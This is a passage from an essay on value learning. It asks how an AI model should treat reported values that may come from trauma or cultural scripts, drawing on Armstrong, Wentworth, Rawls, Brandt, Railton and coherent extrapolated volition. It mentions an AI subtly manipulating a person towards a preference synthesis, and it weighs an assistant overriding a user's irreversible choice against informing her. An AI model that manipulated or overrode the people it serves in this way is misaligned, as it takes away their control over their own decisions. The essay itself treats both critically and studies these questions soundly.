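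Ruth's case is different if her report is a script that she would recite whatever she valued. A script isn't a noisy reading of her value, so averaging it in only adds an error. Suppose the assistant allows a 20% chance of this, and a 20% chance that her choices had nothing to do with independence. (She may have learned to drive because her husband's eyesight is failing.) A source that fails in either way could have produced any figure between −5 and 5. Before looking at the figures, the assistant would then believe:

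| Which source is sound | Probability before | Probability after | Best estimate of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | about 0% | −0.5 |
| Only her choices | 16% | 44% | +1 |
| Only her report | 16% | 44% | −2 |
| Neither | 4% | 11% | 0 |

We can drop the first row because two sound estimates would almost never differ by 3, which is more than four times the standard error of the difference. That leaves two main possibilities that are far apart, with very little in between.

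The expected weight is now 0.44 × (−2) + 0.44 × 1 + 0.11 × 0 ≈ −0.44, almost the same as the average, so if the assistant had to act at once, it would do much the same thing under either model. The difference is in how much it would gain by asking first. Suppose it could help Ruth take on the corner shop's books, which would be worth w to her, while leaving things alone is worth 0. With an expected weight below zero, it would leave things alone. But if it could first find out which source to trust, there is a 44% chance that it would learn the weight is +1 and help her, so finding out is worth about 0.44. Under the averaging model, the assistant is already 92% sure that the weight is negative, so even a perfect answer is worth only about 0.01 and it would probably never ask.

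A useful question is one that Ruth would answer differently in the two cases. Asking her again whether wives need money of their own would not help, since she would say no either way. The assistant might instead ask whether she would put £2,000 from an aunt's will in her own account or the joint one. People in her town probably have no stock answer to that question. She would pick her own account 73% of the time if the weight is +1, but only 12% of the time if it is −2, so that answer would favour her choices over her report by about six to one. Picking the joint account would favour her report by about three to one. The assistant could also ask whether she would go on driving if her husband's eyes improved.

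While it waits for an answer, the assistant should avoid actions that rule out either possibility. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this only in a simulated toy kitchen, with no human participants. One source of evidence favoured cake and the other avocado toast. Both start from dough, so the best plan is to make dough and stop. But if both sources might be wrong and the person might want pasta, the robot should leave the flour unused. No single method did well in both situations, because methods that allow for more errors get less done.

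Even if the answer is −2, the value might still be malformed. Someone also has to supply the two 20% figures and decide that reciting a script isn't a way of valuing something.

### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda meant to make such decisions explicit. Its goal is to combine all of a person's preferences at a given time into one utility function.

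The value function is built from what Armstrong calls partial preferences. A person has one when they imagine two situations that differ in a single respect and find one of them better. Someone who avoids an alley for fear of being mugged is comparing a walk with a mugging to a walk without one, and ignoring the rest of the world. Armstrong defines these comparisons as the person's preferences. This is a normative assumption, and it avoids the theorem that any behaviour fits any values, because that theorem doesn't cover what goes on inside a person's head.

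The person has never made most of the comparisons, so the agenda includes those they would make if asked. The questions have to be short and fairly ordinary. Ruth's answer about her aunt's money would count, but her answer after an hour of clever argument would not, since a long enough conversation can create a new preference. Armstrong also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what we would owe to plants if they were conscious, because people's concepts may stop making sense there.

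The next step is to extend the preferences beyond the situations that produced them. For example, a fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. Armstrong at first thought standard machine learning could do this. One reader objected that they valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't yet do this, and assigned the problem to an earlier stage, where the system has to work out what a person's concepts refer to.

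The extended preferences then have to go onto a common scale, so that they can be added up according to how strongly the person holds them:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + …

Here each u scores an outcome x by one preference, and each w is that preference's weight. Suppose Ruth gives independence a weight of 1 and her neighbours' approval a weight of 2. If keeping the shop's books scores +1 for independence and −1 for approval, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, so she is better off not keeping them. Armstrong expects that adding preferences together will usually produce a compromise. For example, a charitable person with murderous urges could do good works by day and play violent games in the evening.

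When preferences are added together, a big gain on one can outweigh the complete loss of another. Armstrong therefore separates out preferences about what sort of person to be, and considers combining them with a smoothed minimum, which gives the most influence to whichever preference is least satisfied. For someone who wants to be both honest and brave, becoming much braver would then not make up for losing all honesty.

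### Values the person wishes they lacked

Meta-preferences change the weights on other preferences. If Ruth wishes she cared less about what the neighbours think, the synthesis might cut the weight on their approval from 2 to 0.5. The total is then 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so she is better off taking it. Armstrong is willing to let the weight on an ordinary preference fall to zero if the person disowns it, but is less sure about preferences that form part of someone's identity. Meta-preferences also don't automatically override other preferences. For example, a vague wish to live up to some formal standard shouldn't overrule a deep love for a particular person.

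Feelings that people only partly disown are harder to fit into a value function than feelings they disown entirely. Someone afraid of flying may want the fear gone. But people who know that a fairground ride is safe still want to feel some fear on it, just not enough to cripple them.

Under this scheme, a value that came from trauma loses weight if the person disowns it or if it depends on a false belief. For instance, if a wish to marry someone depended on a mistake about how happy the marriage would be, Armstrong would drop that wish and keep the underlying wish to be happy. Marta's deference to her husband would lose weight if she wished she could stand up to him. She says she likes things as they are, so her deference would keep its full weight unless it depended on a false belief.

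The wish to be rid of a value can itself be the problem. Friedman's obedient wife wants to stop minding the dishes, so the synthesis would weaken her reluctance, the part of her that looks healthiest. When a critic pointed out that many people have terrible meta-preferences, Armstrong proposed giving more weight to their ordinary preferences. But then someone else has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible. Armstrong also accepts that a bigoted or selfish person will get a bigoted or selfish utility function. The aim is to represent people as they are now, not to bring their judgements and principles into reflective equilibrium.

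Several safeguards are meant to prevent a disastrous result. The system must not be able to influence the answers it learns from. The synthesis includes broad preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, which should steer it away from any combination of narrower preferences that would lead to that outcome. Designers can also check the finished function against criteria that don't fit into it. Armstrong argues that even a rough approximation of the synthesis would avoid most catastrophes, because if we can easily see that people wouldn't want to live without any human contact, a very intelligent AI could see it too. That argument works only if the synthesis, which the AI would be approximating, defines human preferences well.

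One of Armstrong's suggestions undermines the first safeguard. People tend to reject values that somebody else assigns to them, so Ruth might well disagree if a machine told her what she really preferred. Armstrong suggests involving people in the synthesis, which seems sensible. He also suggests that an AI might subtly manipulate a person towards the result if we were confident it was safe, but then Ruth's agreement would no longer be evidence that the synthesis had got her values right.

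The agenda is mostly a plan. Armstrong gave it at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI and a 95% chance of producing some ideas useful elsewhere. It depends on reading people's mental models, which nobody can do yet. Until somebody can, an assistant would have to use what people say when they are likely to be truthful, and it would still need all the checks on reports.

### Feelings as evidence

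In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell start from the fact that people find out they were wrong about what they valued. One of their examples is pursuing something for years and then concluding that it was "more a social script than my own values". On this view, values are structures inside the mind that nobody observes directly, and both stated and revealed preferences are fallible proxies for them. Ruth's statement that she doesn't want independence would therefore be a hypothesis about her values.

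The evidence for such hypotheses is reward, which here means the feelings of pleasure or disgust that the brain produces in response to things. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tries escamoles, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. The person then learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and thinks less of them. Hearing that escamoles are healthy raises the person's estimate of their value without any new feeling, because the person already values health. Finally, the person reflects that people automatically feel disgust at putting insects in their mouths. The person would have felt this disgust even without having anything against escamoles, so it was weak evidence, and the estimate rises again.

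Ruth's case illustrates this last step, known as explaining away. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that she does or doesn't dislike work, and she feels dread on visiting an office. If people who dislike work feel this 80% of the time and others 10% of the time, the probability that she dislikes work rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%. Now suppose the assistant learns about the assault in her first job, and thinks that fear alone would produce the dread 90% of the time. She would then feel it 98% of the time if she disliked work and 91% of the time if she didn't, so the probability falls back to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.91) ≈ 52%. Her dread is now almost no evidence of whether she dislikes work, and an assistant that concluded from it that she secretly wants a job would be making up a value for her.

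### When fear or approval produces the feeling

The calculation treats fear as separate from what Ruth values. That is plausible for an inborn disgust at insects, but less so for a fear she has lived with for fifteen years. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, the sequel by Wentworth and Lorell, offers a way to tell a changed value from a corrupted signal. A person has values to the extent that one consistent set of them compactly explains the rewards they feel. If the rewards change and stay changed, as they often do when people have children, the simplest explanation is that their values changed, whereas a drug rush is easier to explain as interference with the signal.

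Ruth's fear might count as either by this standard. If she dreads only rooms where a man could shut the door behind her, "she fears being trapped" explains her feelings better than "she dislikes work". If she has had no interest in any kind of paid work since, the standard suggests that her values changed, even though an assault caused the change.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's reward system with AI safety in mind, doubts that people separate the two as neutrally as this implies. In the comments, he notes that some drug users say the drug is hijacking them, while others say they love it. The two groups differ in whether they like the idea of themselves taking it, and other people's opinions may well have influenced that. If Ruth dismisses her pleasure in driving as a silly craving, she may only be repeating what a good wife is supposed to think.

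Approval raises the same difficulty. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth suggests that people look for their values by noticing what they yearn for when they imagine it, and contrasts this with what others tell them to value. Byrnes replied with the example of a twelve-year-old who has copied older girls' taste in clothes and is sincerely thrilled by it. Wentworth accepted that a copied taste can be a real value. The test is whether the clothes themselves excite her or she wants people to like her, in which case being liked is the value.

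An assistant could adapt this test by asking Ruth to imagine that nobody would ever know how she spent her days. If staying at home still appeals to her, its appeal doesn't seem to depend on the neighbours. But Byrnes thinks that people get small rewards from picturing how they look to others, perhaps thousands of times a day. If that is right, imagining that nobody would know isn't enough to stop Ruth's sense of how she looks to others from influencing her answer.

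Felt reward can also miss values altogether. One commenter endorses helping sick friends but feels only annoyance at the thought of buying their groceries. Another asks about a sadist who enjoys torturing animals and has only learned that it is wrong. Wentworth accepts that the enjoyment would be that person's value and the prohibition would not. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the account. Aronowitz argues more generally, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, that neither the reward of outcomes nor the expected value of actions fully explains what values are.

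Felt reward therefore seems most useful as a third source of evidence, alongside words and choices. The assistant can't observe it and would have to ask Ruth about it. Still, "How did you feel on the drive home from the shop?" is a better question than "Do you value independence?", because it concerns one recent occasion and she is less likely to have a stock answer.

### Whether there is one value function to find

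All these methods assume that Ruth gives independence a particular weight, which we can estimate from the evidence. Alexey Turchin, who writes on risks from AI, doubts that human values exist in this sense. He compares them to a mountain with several summits, which we can describe as one mountain, two or three, depending on how closely we look, and we can't find out which description is right by measuring further.

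Turchin cites evidence that values predict behaviour badly. In a 1973 experiment by Darley and Batson, seminary students passed a man lying in their path on the way to give a sermon. Only about 10% of those in a hurry helped him, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. Turchin also cites a review by the psychologists Ross and Nisbett, which reported a correlation of at most 0.3 between people's traits or past behaviour and what they do in a new situation. That would account for at most 9% of the variation.

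The seminary result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hurried students may have cared about both the man and being late. But that explanation leads to another of Turchin's points, that steady behaviour can be a balance between opposing forces. Ruth's savings account might be a compromise between her wish for freedom and her fear of gossip. If she moved to a city where nobody gossiped, a single weight fitted to her present life could be badly wrong.

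Incomplete preferences also cause problems. Someone who can't rank political freedom against material security may say they prefer one and then choose the other, without either being a mistake. The assistant would assume that one of the two was unreliable and keep asking questions to find out which, even though neither was.

Armstrong largely agrees with the diagnosis. Designers construct the agenda's utility function, guided by the person's preferences, and there is no true one to discover. Armstrong still wants a utility function because less orderly preferences would probably drift as a powerful system acted on them, and he thinks starting from an adequate function is safer than hoping the drift ends well. Several different constructions might be adequate, as long as each avoids disaster.

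Turchin was impressed but objected that a synthesis built on one theory of the mind could give a different result from one built on another, and that a theory can be consistent without giving good results. Armstrong asked whether either result would be dramatically wrong. That may be the right question for humanity as a whole, since any outcome most people would find acceptable is better than a catastrophe. It is less reassuring for one person, because two syntheses could both keep Ruth safe, fed and fairly content while only one gave her the shop's books to keep.

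## Correcting values by reflection

Armstrong's synthesis is meant to represent people as they are now, including their bigotry. Many philosophers would instead give authority to the values a person would hold after careful thought or with better information. If that worked, an assistant would hardly need a separate theory of malformed values, because the malformed ones would be those the person gave up in the process.

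The best-known method of this kind comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who called it reflective equilibrium in a 1971 book. People compare their judgements about particular cases with principles that might explain them, and revise either until the two agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

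The example of Leah, who is 29, shows how it treats a cultural script. She grew up hearing that a good daughter never refuses her family, and she believes it. She has paid her brother's debts twice and spends most weekends driving her father to hospital. Now her mother wants her to move back home, and Leah asks an assistant to help her think it over.

### Which judgements to start from

Leah begins by writing down what she thinks about some cases:

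- It is right to give up her weekends for her father.
- Her brother did nothing wrong when he told their mother that he wouldn't move home.
- It would be wrong to lie to the police for an uncle.
- Refusing to pay her brother's debts would have been unforgivable. (She thought this while her mother was crying on the phone.)
- She owes her family nothing. (She thought this the night before a holiday they wanted her to cancel.)

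Rawls would keep only what he calls considered judgements, made when the person is reasonably well informed, is not scared or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. He would presumably also discard answers given in a hurry. Leah was upset when she made the judgement about the debts, and had a holiday to gain when she decided that she owed her family nothing, so she sets aside both judgements, one in favour of the rule and one against it. Applied strictly, the filter would also remove her view about the weekends, since she has something to lose there as well. She can get round this by asking what another daughter should do in her place.

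Rawls also discards judgements that people make hesitantly, which is a worse problem here. Leah is certain that good daughters don't refuse, because she has heard it all her life, but she is only faintly uneasy that nobody says the same to sons. If she drops the unease because it is faint, she loses her main reason to doubt the rule before she has considered any arguments. The encyclopedia describes a similar objection, about someone with far-right convictions who feels a weak pull towards equality and liberty. It would be safer to keep faint judgements and record that they are faint.

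### Revising cases and principles

"Never refuse your family" explains why Leah should drive her father, but it conflicts with her views about the police and her brother. She can resolve the first conflict by limiting the rule to lawful requests. The second is harder to resolve. She could restrict the rule to daughters, decide that her brother was wrong after all, or replace the rule with "help your family when they badly need it and you can bear the burden". The method allows all three, because people may revise a judgement to fit a principle or a principle to fit a judgement.

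If she stops after tidying up what she already thought, she has reached a *narrow* equilibrium, and the script may be almost unchanged. The philosopher Norman Daniels, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry on the subject, compares this to working out the grammar behind a person's speech, because it describes their moral outlook without showing that they ought to have it.

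A *wide* equilibrium also has to fit rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and the person's other beliefs about people and society. Leah might consider that her mother coped when her brother refused, that families in her town rely on daughters because paid care is expensive, and that her religion tells all children to honour their parents. Daniels adds that such background beliefs should have some support of their own. If Leah defends the rule by saying that women are naturally self-sacrificing, and her only evidence is that good daughters never refuse, she has restated the rule without giving it new support.

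She will probably drop the rule if she is sure that sons and daughters owe the same and can't honestly blame her brother. She may keep it if her faith requires as much of sons, she knows what she would give up by moving home, and she concludes that her brother let the family down. If she keeps it, she might state it in the same words as before, but she would no longer merely be reciting it.

Philosophers disagree about whether the judgements people start with deserve extra weight. Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favour, which ties the result to something outside the theory. Michael DePaul allows for something like a conversion, in which a person abandons most of what they used to think. A presumption would favour the values a person was brought up with, but without one, reading a persuasive book could lead them to give up values they had good reason to keep.

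### Why reflection can end in different places

Three of the claims Leah finds attractive can't all be true:

- **A:** A good daughter never refuses her family.
- **B:** Sons and daughters owe their families the same.
- **C:** A good son may sometimes refuse.

A and B together imply that a good son never refuses, which contradicts C. Any two of the claims are consistent, so Leah can make her views coherent by giving up one. She can give up C and blame her brother, give up B and accept that daughters owe more, or give up A, the rule itself. If she becomes surer of a claim once she has built on it, she will tend to keep whichever two she settles first. An assistant that opened with equality and her brother would lead her out of the script, while one that opened with her father's illness and her faith might lead her further into it.

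Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect.

Rawls accepted that even one person may have no unique equilibrium. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests tracing two conflicting results back to the point where they diverged and asking whether either step was a mistake. If neither was, both views may be equally justified. An assistant could also take Leah through the questions in several orders on different days. If she drops the rule every time, the order doesn't explain it. If her conclusion keeps changing with the order, she has no settled view for the assistant to record.

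Critics such as Peter Singer and Joseph Raz also complain that the wide method is nearly empty, because it treats every objection as one more thing to consider. Scanlon largely agrees, but points out that the method forbids exempting any class of judgements from revision or excluding one in advance. That is a reasonable defence of a method for philosophers, but it helps a designer much less, since the designer still has to decide which arguments Leah hears and when she has heard enough.

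### Coherence among bad judgements

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that making beliefs coherent doesn't make them credible. In the words of Daniels's entry, "coherent fictions are still only fictions". Marta's views about her husband's judgement, her quarrelsome neighbours and the value of a peaceful home already fit together well, but they may all come from her father's violence.

Rawls's filter may even make things worse for Marta. It removes judgements made in fear, but Marta avoids fear by deferring. The filter would therefore keep "I like leaving it to him", which she thinks when she is calm, and remove "I wanted the other house", which she thinks with a racing heart.

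Defenders reply that someone seeking a wide equilibrium also has to consider how she formed her judgements. Marta could learn how children of violent parents come to avoid conflict, and revise her views accordingly. Defenders also argue that nobody can remove bad judgements at the start without already relying on a moral theory. But a theory changes the equilibrium only if the person finds it convincing, so if Marta hears the psychology and isn't convinced, she can keep her deference and still be in equilibrium. Some defenders compare such people to a scientist so committed to creationism that following scientific procedure doesn't help. That seems a fair defence of the method, but an assistant couldn't tell from Marta's calm, consistent answers whether she was such a case.

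### Brandt's test by vivid information

Brandt wanted to test whether desires are rational without relying on moral judgements. *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, by Sennett, explains the procedure, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may praise or reward them, invoke an authority or help them relax, because only facts and logic may influence the result. A desire or aversion is rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational if it would not. Brandt asked only whether people would still have a preference, whereas Bruckner asked whether they would endorse it.

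Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes four sources of mistaken desires on this account:

- false beliefs, as when someone becomes a stockbroker to please parents who only want them to be happy
- advertising or cultural bias instead of experience, as when someone dislikes a low-prestige job they might have enjoyed
- untypical examples, as when one bite leads to a fear of all dogs
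- severe early deprivation, as when a powerless child grows into an adult who craves power.

Leah's rule might come from the second source, since she has never found out what happens when she refuses. Many values left by trauma come from the third. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the same book, Piper gives the example of children whose parents punished them for playing, and who grow up averse to relaxation and humour. Brandt would call this aversion irrational, because they are treating an accident of their own childhood as a general truth about play. The remedy is to keep noticing the difference between then and now. If Marta's husband has never hurt her, she would repeatedly picture disagreeing with him and then with her father, until she stopped reacting to both in the same way.

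Suppose she does this for a year and still feels sick at the thought of an argument. Her aversion is then rational by Brandt's definition. He accepted that some aversions, learned firmly at an early age, may resist every attempt to extinguish them: "By my definition these qualify as rational." So the values left by the deepest damage are the hardest to criticize on his account. Therapists might still help Marta by methods Brandt excludes, such as teaching her to relax, but that wouldn't make her aversion irrational by his definition.

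Sennett considers this a serious mistake, because it also makes an alcoholic's craving rational if knowing the harm doesn't weaken it. Sennett suggests that desires that facts don't affect could be neither rational nor irrational. Marta's aversion seems to be one of these, but then the assistant couldn't use the test to judge the most worrying cases.

The test can also be too harsh. Brandt noticed that if a desire were irrational whenever reminders of its origin might weaken it, we would have to condemn a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. Leah might find that thinking hard about where her feelings came from weakened both her rule and her love for her father. Piper concludes that Brandt's test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. Calling a desire unhealthy also seems to bring back the value judgements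 that Brandt wanted to avoid.

Daniels replies that if society has corrupted people's moral judgements, as Brandt complains, it has corrupted their desires too, and that facts and logic alone can't remove the bias. Leah may know every relevant fact about her mother and still want her approval more than anything.

### Advice from a fully informed self

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, also appeals to information, arguing that what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you, considering your actual situation, would want you to want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why the informed self advises you instead of choosing for itself. An uneducated labourer's informed self, having learned the joy of proving theorems, might want a difficult problem to work on, but that has little bearing on what would be good for the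 labourer.

Marta's adviser would know what it is like to disagree with someone and be safe, and how Marta would feel if she tried it soon. If Marta's fear would pass after a few attempts, the adviser might want her to want a say. If it would never pass, the adviser might want her to go on liking things as they are. So a value's traumatic origin isn't enough reason to reject it, and two women with the same history could get opposite advice.

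It is unclear what standard the adviser would use. People can want things for others for selfish reasons, as John does in Shemmer's example when he wants his neighbour to clean their shared path. Marta's adviser might find her timidity embarrassing and want it gone. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's good, which the account was supposed to define.

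Connie Rosati and David Sobel raised two further difficulties in the 1990s. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, describes the first as a gap between the adviser's concerns and the person's own. A tactless man's adviser, for example, needs empathy to understand how much the man hurts his friends. If the man has no empathy, he may not care what this more sensitive version of himself wants. Marta could likewise object that her adviser isn't her, because the adviser was never afraid.

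The second objection is that no such adviser could exist. To compare a life of sympathy with a life of determined insensitivity, the adviser has to appreciate each from the inside, and each requires a different sort of person. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* sets out Sobel's version, which finds a problem with each of three kinds of adviser. An adviser who hasn't lived the lives may lack information that only experience provides. One who lives them in turn and remembers them all brings knowledge into each life that its real owner wouldn't have. For example, an adviser who remembers thirty safe years can't feel the relief that Marta gets from giving way. One who forgets each life before starting the next may judge them differently at different times, with no obvious way to settle the disagreement.

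These arguments work best against accounts that require *full* information. Norlin points out that they don't apply to an account based on what the person is capable of knowing. Gwern similarly rejects Sobel's assumption that the adviser must never err, since no way of judging lives could meet that standard. A reader of Gwern's summary added that if equally well-informed advisers disagree, the two lives may be incomparable, which fits people whose preferences are incomplete. Rosati also worries that the adviser would ignore people's ideals about who to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers by counting those ideals among people's present motives. A modest version is also the only one an assistant could use. The assistant can't show Marta every life she might have led, but it can tell her truthfully how other couples argue and make up.

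David Enoch asks why we should improve our desires if they determine what is good for us. It makes sense to replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, every reading would be correct. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone comparing flavours of ice cream should clear their palate between tastes, even though only their own liking makes one flavour their favourite.

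This is a good answer, and it also limits what reflection may do to a value left by trauma. It justifies correcting Marta's idea of what an argument with her husband would be like, but not giving her a bolder temperament and then asking what she wants, because the reply would come from someone with different tastes.

### Extrapolating everyone at once

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI predicts what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". The AI then acts on the wishes that converge. Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, quotes the definition and adds that Yudkowsky reportedly considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as it appeared, but that no replacement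 has been widely accepted.

Each part of the definition would treat Marta's deference differently. Knowing more would correct any false belief behind it. Becoming the person she wishes she were would change nothing, because she doesn't wish to be different. Growing up further among other people might slowly make her less afraid. And since her deference came from one man's violence, it might be left out simply because too few other people share it.

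Leah's rule has a better chance of surviving, because many societies teach daughters something like it. Looking for convergence should remove rare distortions more reliably than common ones, unless the common ones have already disappeared as people learned more. Nobody can run the extrapolation to find out. Dearnaley also doubts we know whether it would settle on an answer at all, or whether there would be only one.

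Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, questions whether an idealised self has any special authority. Marta has many possible improved selves, including one who has spent a year among couples who argue, one who has read all the philosophers, and one whose fear a therapist has treated. If they want different things, it is hard to see what would make one of them the real Marta. Carlsmith thinks the idea might work better under some strong empirical assumptions, presumably including that different ways of idealising a person lead to much the same values.

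Without such assumptions, Carlsmith keeps the more ordinary claims that people can be mistaken about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give to various processes and hypothetical selves. At some point they have to create themselves instead of trying to approximate the person they would become. This seems right for Marta. A good prediction of what she would want after therapy is worth telling her about, but whether it should outweigh what she wants now is partly up to her.

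### Values that forbid the question

Reflection can't correct the values of someone who won't reflect. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics, certain they are right, resist further reflection and try to lock in their current values. It adds that they might endorse those values even after idealisation, so an AI that faithfully served a fanatic could do enormous harm.

These are separate problems. Scripts far milder than fanaticism can prevent reflection. For instance, if Leah's town also taught her that a good daughter doesn't even think about refusing, she would feel disloyal as soon as she wrote down her first doubt. If she stopped there, the assistant would learn nothing about what she would have concluded, and a gentler start might still work.

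A fanatic who reflects thoroughly and keeps the same values is a bigger challenge, because the method offers no further correction. We can only guess how many fanatics would do so, since nobody has put them through ideal reflection. Scanlon can say that a person may search for equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in the result. But we can't say that about a particular fanatic without using our own judgements about cruelty or freedom, which the fanatic rejects.

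### An evolutionary standard instead

Dearnaley wants to replace extrapolation with a scientific account of what people value and why. Evolution shaped human moral intuitions, so evolutionary psychology could describe them and predict when they will go wrong, for example in conditions unlike those in which they evolved. On this account, AI systems would count as tools that people make for their own benefit, as beavers build dams.

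Dearnaley accepts that evolved intuitions don't amount to a utility function. They rank some outcomes clearly, such as human survival over extinction, but leave many others unranked, so a great many utility functions are compatible with them. This is more realistic than assuming that people have a hidden utility for every outcome. But it also means that the theory gives the least guidance on the questions people disagree about most. For example, evolved concern for relatives supports Leah's rule, an evolved sense of fairness counts against it, and biology doesn't determine how she should weigh them.

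The theory of error has a similar difficulty with individuals. If an error is whatever reduces a person's chances of leaving descendants, Anselm's life in the monastery is a serious error, and Marta's habit of placating a dangerous father may have been a success. If an error is a response that no longer suits its surroundings, Marta's fear of a gentle husband is an error, but someone still has to decide what a response should suit. Dearnaley presents the theory as a description of human moral intuitions, not as a claim about what is right. Singer, by contrast, uses the same evolutionary history to argue that intuitions formed in conditions that no longer exist deserve little trust. Biological evidence can't settle this disagreement, which is about how much authority an evolved intuition has.

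### Trying it with real people

Some philosophers have involved other people in their reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Wolff and de Shalit, in a study of disadvantage, interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, then revised their theory in response. In Moral Graph Elicitation, members of the public took one small step in this kind of reflection when they judged which of two values was wiser.

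Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built reflection into the training of a personal reward model. Their system, based on GPT-3.5, showed people a computer-controlled character picking apples on a small grid divided into four owners' orchards. Each person had to teach the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour:

1. The system chose a varied set of examples, and the person said whether each was respectful and why.
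2. It guessed which features the person was relying on, and suggested others they might consider. The person explained why these did or didn't matter, and could go back and revise their answers.
3. It then looked for the example it was least sure about. If p is its probability that an example is respectful and q its probability that it isn't, its uncertainty is 1 − |p − q|. An example it rates 90% to 10% scores 0.2, and one it rates 55% to 45% scores 0.9, so it would ask about the second.
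4. The language model used the whole conversation to judge new examples on the person's behalf.

Twenty-one people at the University of Waterloo took part, and each also labelled 50 scenarios to test the system. Its balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. A version given examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue scored 59%, as did a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's labels. The dialogue system used only four examples per person.

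In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The dialogue system predicted 65% of their choices, compared with 53% without reflection, but with so few participants the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points. Ordinary training did better, reaching 79% with networks trained on 30 of each person's labels and 77% with one network trained on everybody's labels together. In the first study, on respect, pooling the labels had reached only 48%, probably because people disagreed more about what respect meant. Only one pair of participants in that study relied on exactly the same features.

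The dialogue led some people to revise their views. Seven of the 21 repeated the first stage, and several told interviewers that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider what respect involves. Others kept their original definition. But participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so if a suggestion changed someone's definition, only the version with reflection had a record of the change. Part of the 9-point gain may therefore come from the system influencing the answers it later had to predict.

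Blair and colleagues measured how well a model predicts people who have just reflected, not whether reflection improved their values. A conversation of about 16 minutes also falls far short of wide reflective equilibrium. Participants compared cases and features, much as Leah did when she tidied up her rule, but the procedure didn't require them to consider rival moral theories or the origins of their own views. They also had less to overcome, because people aren't raised with expectations about picking apples as they are about being a good daughter.

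## Acting on a report that may be malformed

Suppose Marta asks her assistant to prepare the papers that would put her half of the house in her husband's name. She says that he handles the money anyway. No test can tell the assistant whether this wish goes back to her father's violence, and reflection might not change it, but the assistant still has to respond. It could:

- follow the request and prepare the papers
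- ask again on another day, when her husband isn't there
- offer information or options, such as what she would own if the marriage ended and the name of a lawyer who doesn't work for her husband
- hold off from the irreversible step, by drafting the papers but suggesting that she wait a month before signing
- override her, by refusing to help or by steering her towards keeping her half.

Most requests don't need this much thought. If Marta wants her husband to pick the restaurant, the assistant can book the one he picks, because she can choose the next one. But once she has signed her half of the house over to him, she can get it back only if he agrees.

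*SIGMA* (2026) includes a principle for AI models that favours the milder responses. The model should point out risks the person may not have considered, then respect their choice, because some decisions are not the model's to make. People also seem to distinguish between advice and action. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants could prefer an AI adviser even when it did not recommend the option that best fitted their measured values. But more of them opted out when the AI had more autonomy, and matching both their reasons and their decisions did not guarantee an adviser permission to act. Marta might welcome an argument against the transfer and still object if the assistant blocked it.

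### When overriding pays

Suppose people report 1,000 values to an assistant, and 100 of these are malformed. A test catches 70 of the 100 but wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound ones. The test classifies 88% of the values correctly, but only 70 of the 160 it flags (44%) are malformed.

Now suppose that following a malformed value does 1 unit of harm and overriding a sound one does 3. If p is the probability that a value is malformed, following it costs p on average and overriding it costs 3(1 − p). Overriding is therefore better only if

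p > 3(1 − p), which means p > 75%.

The flagged values fall well short of that. Following all 160 would do 70 units of harm, and overriding them all would do 90 × 3 = 270. With the harm from the 30 malformed values that the test missed, an assistant that overrode every flagged value would do 300 units of harm, compared with 100 for an assistant that had no test and followed every reported value.

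Asking a further question can change the decision. Suppose asking carries a small penalty of 0.05, and the answer flags 80% of malformed values and 10% of sound ones. It would then flag 56 of the 70 malformed values and 9 of the 90 sound ones. Of these 65 flagged values, 86% are malformed, so overriding them is now the better choice. The assistant should follow the other 95, since only 14 of them are malformed.

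The assistant could also give people information and then do as they ask. Suppose the time and irritation amount to a loss of 0.1 per person, and the information leads 40% of those with malformed values to reconsider. If p is the probability that a person's values are malformed, informing them is worthwhile when 0.4p > 0.1, or p > 25%. So the assistant can be justified in informing someone even when its doubt about their values is far too weak to justify overriding them.

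| What the assistant does about the 160 flagged values | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Overrides them all | 270 |
| Follows them all | 70 |
| Offers information, then follows | 58 |
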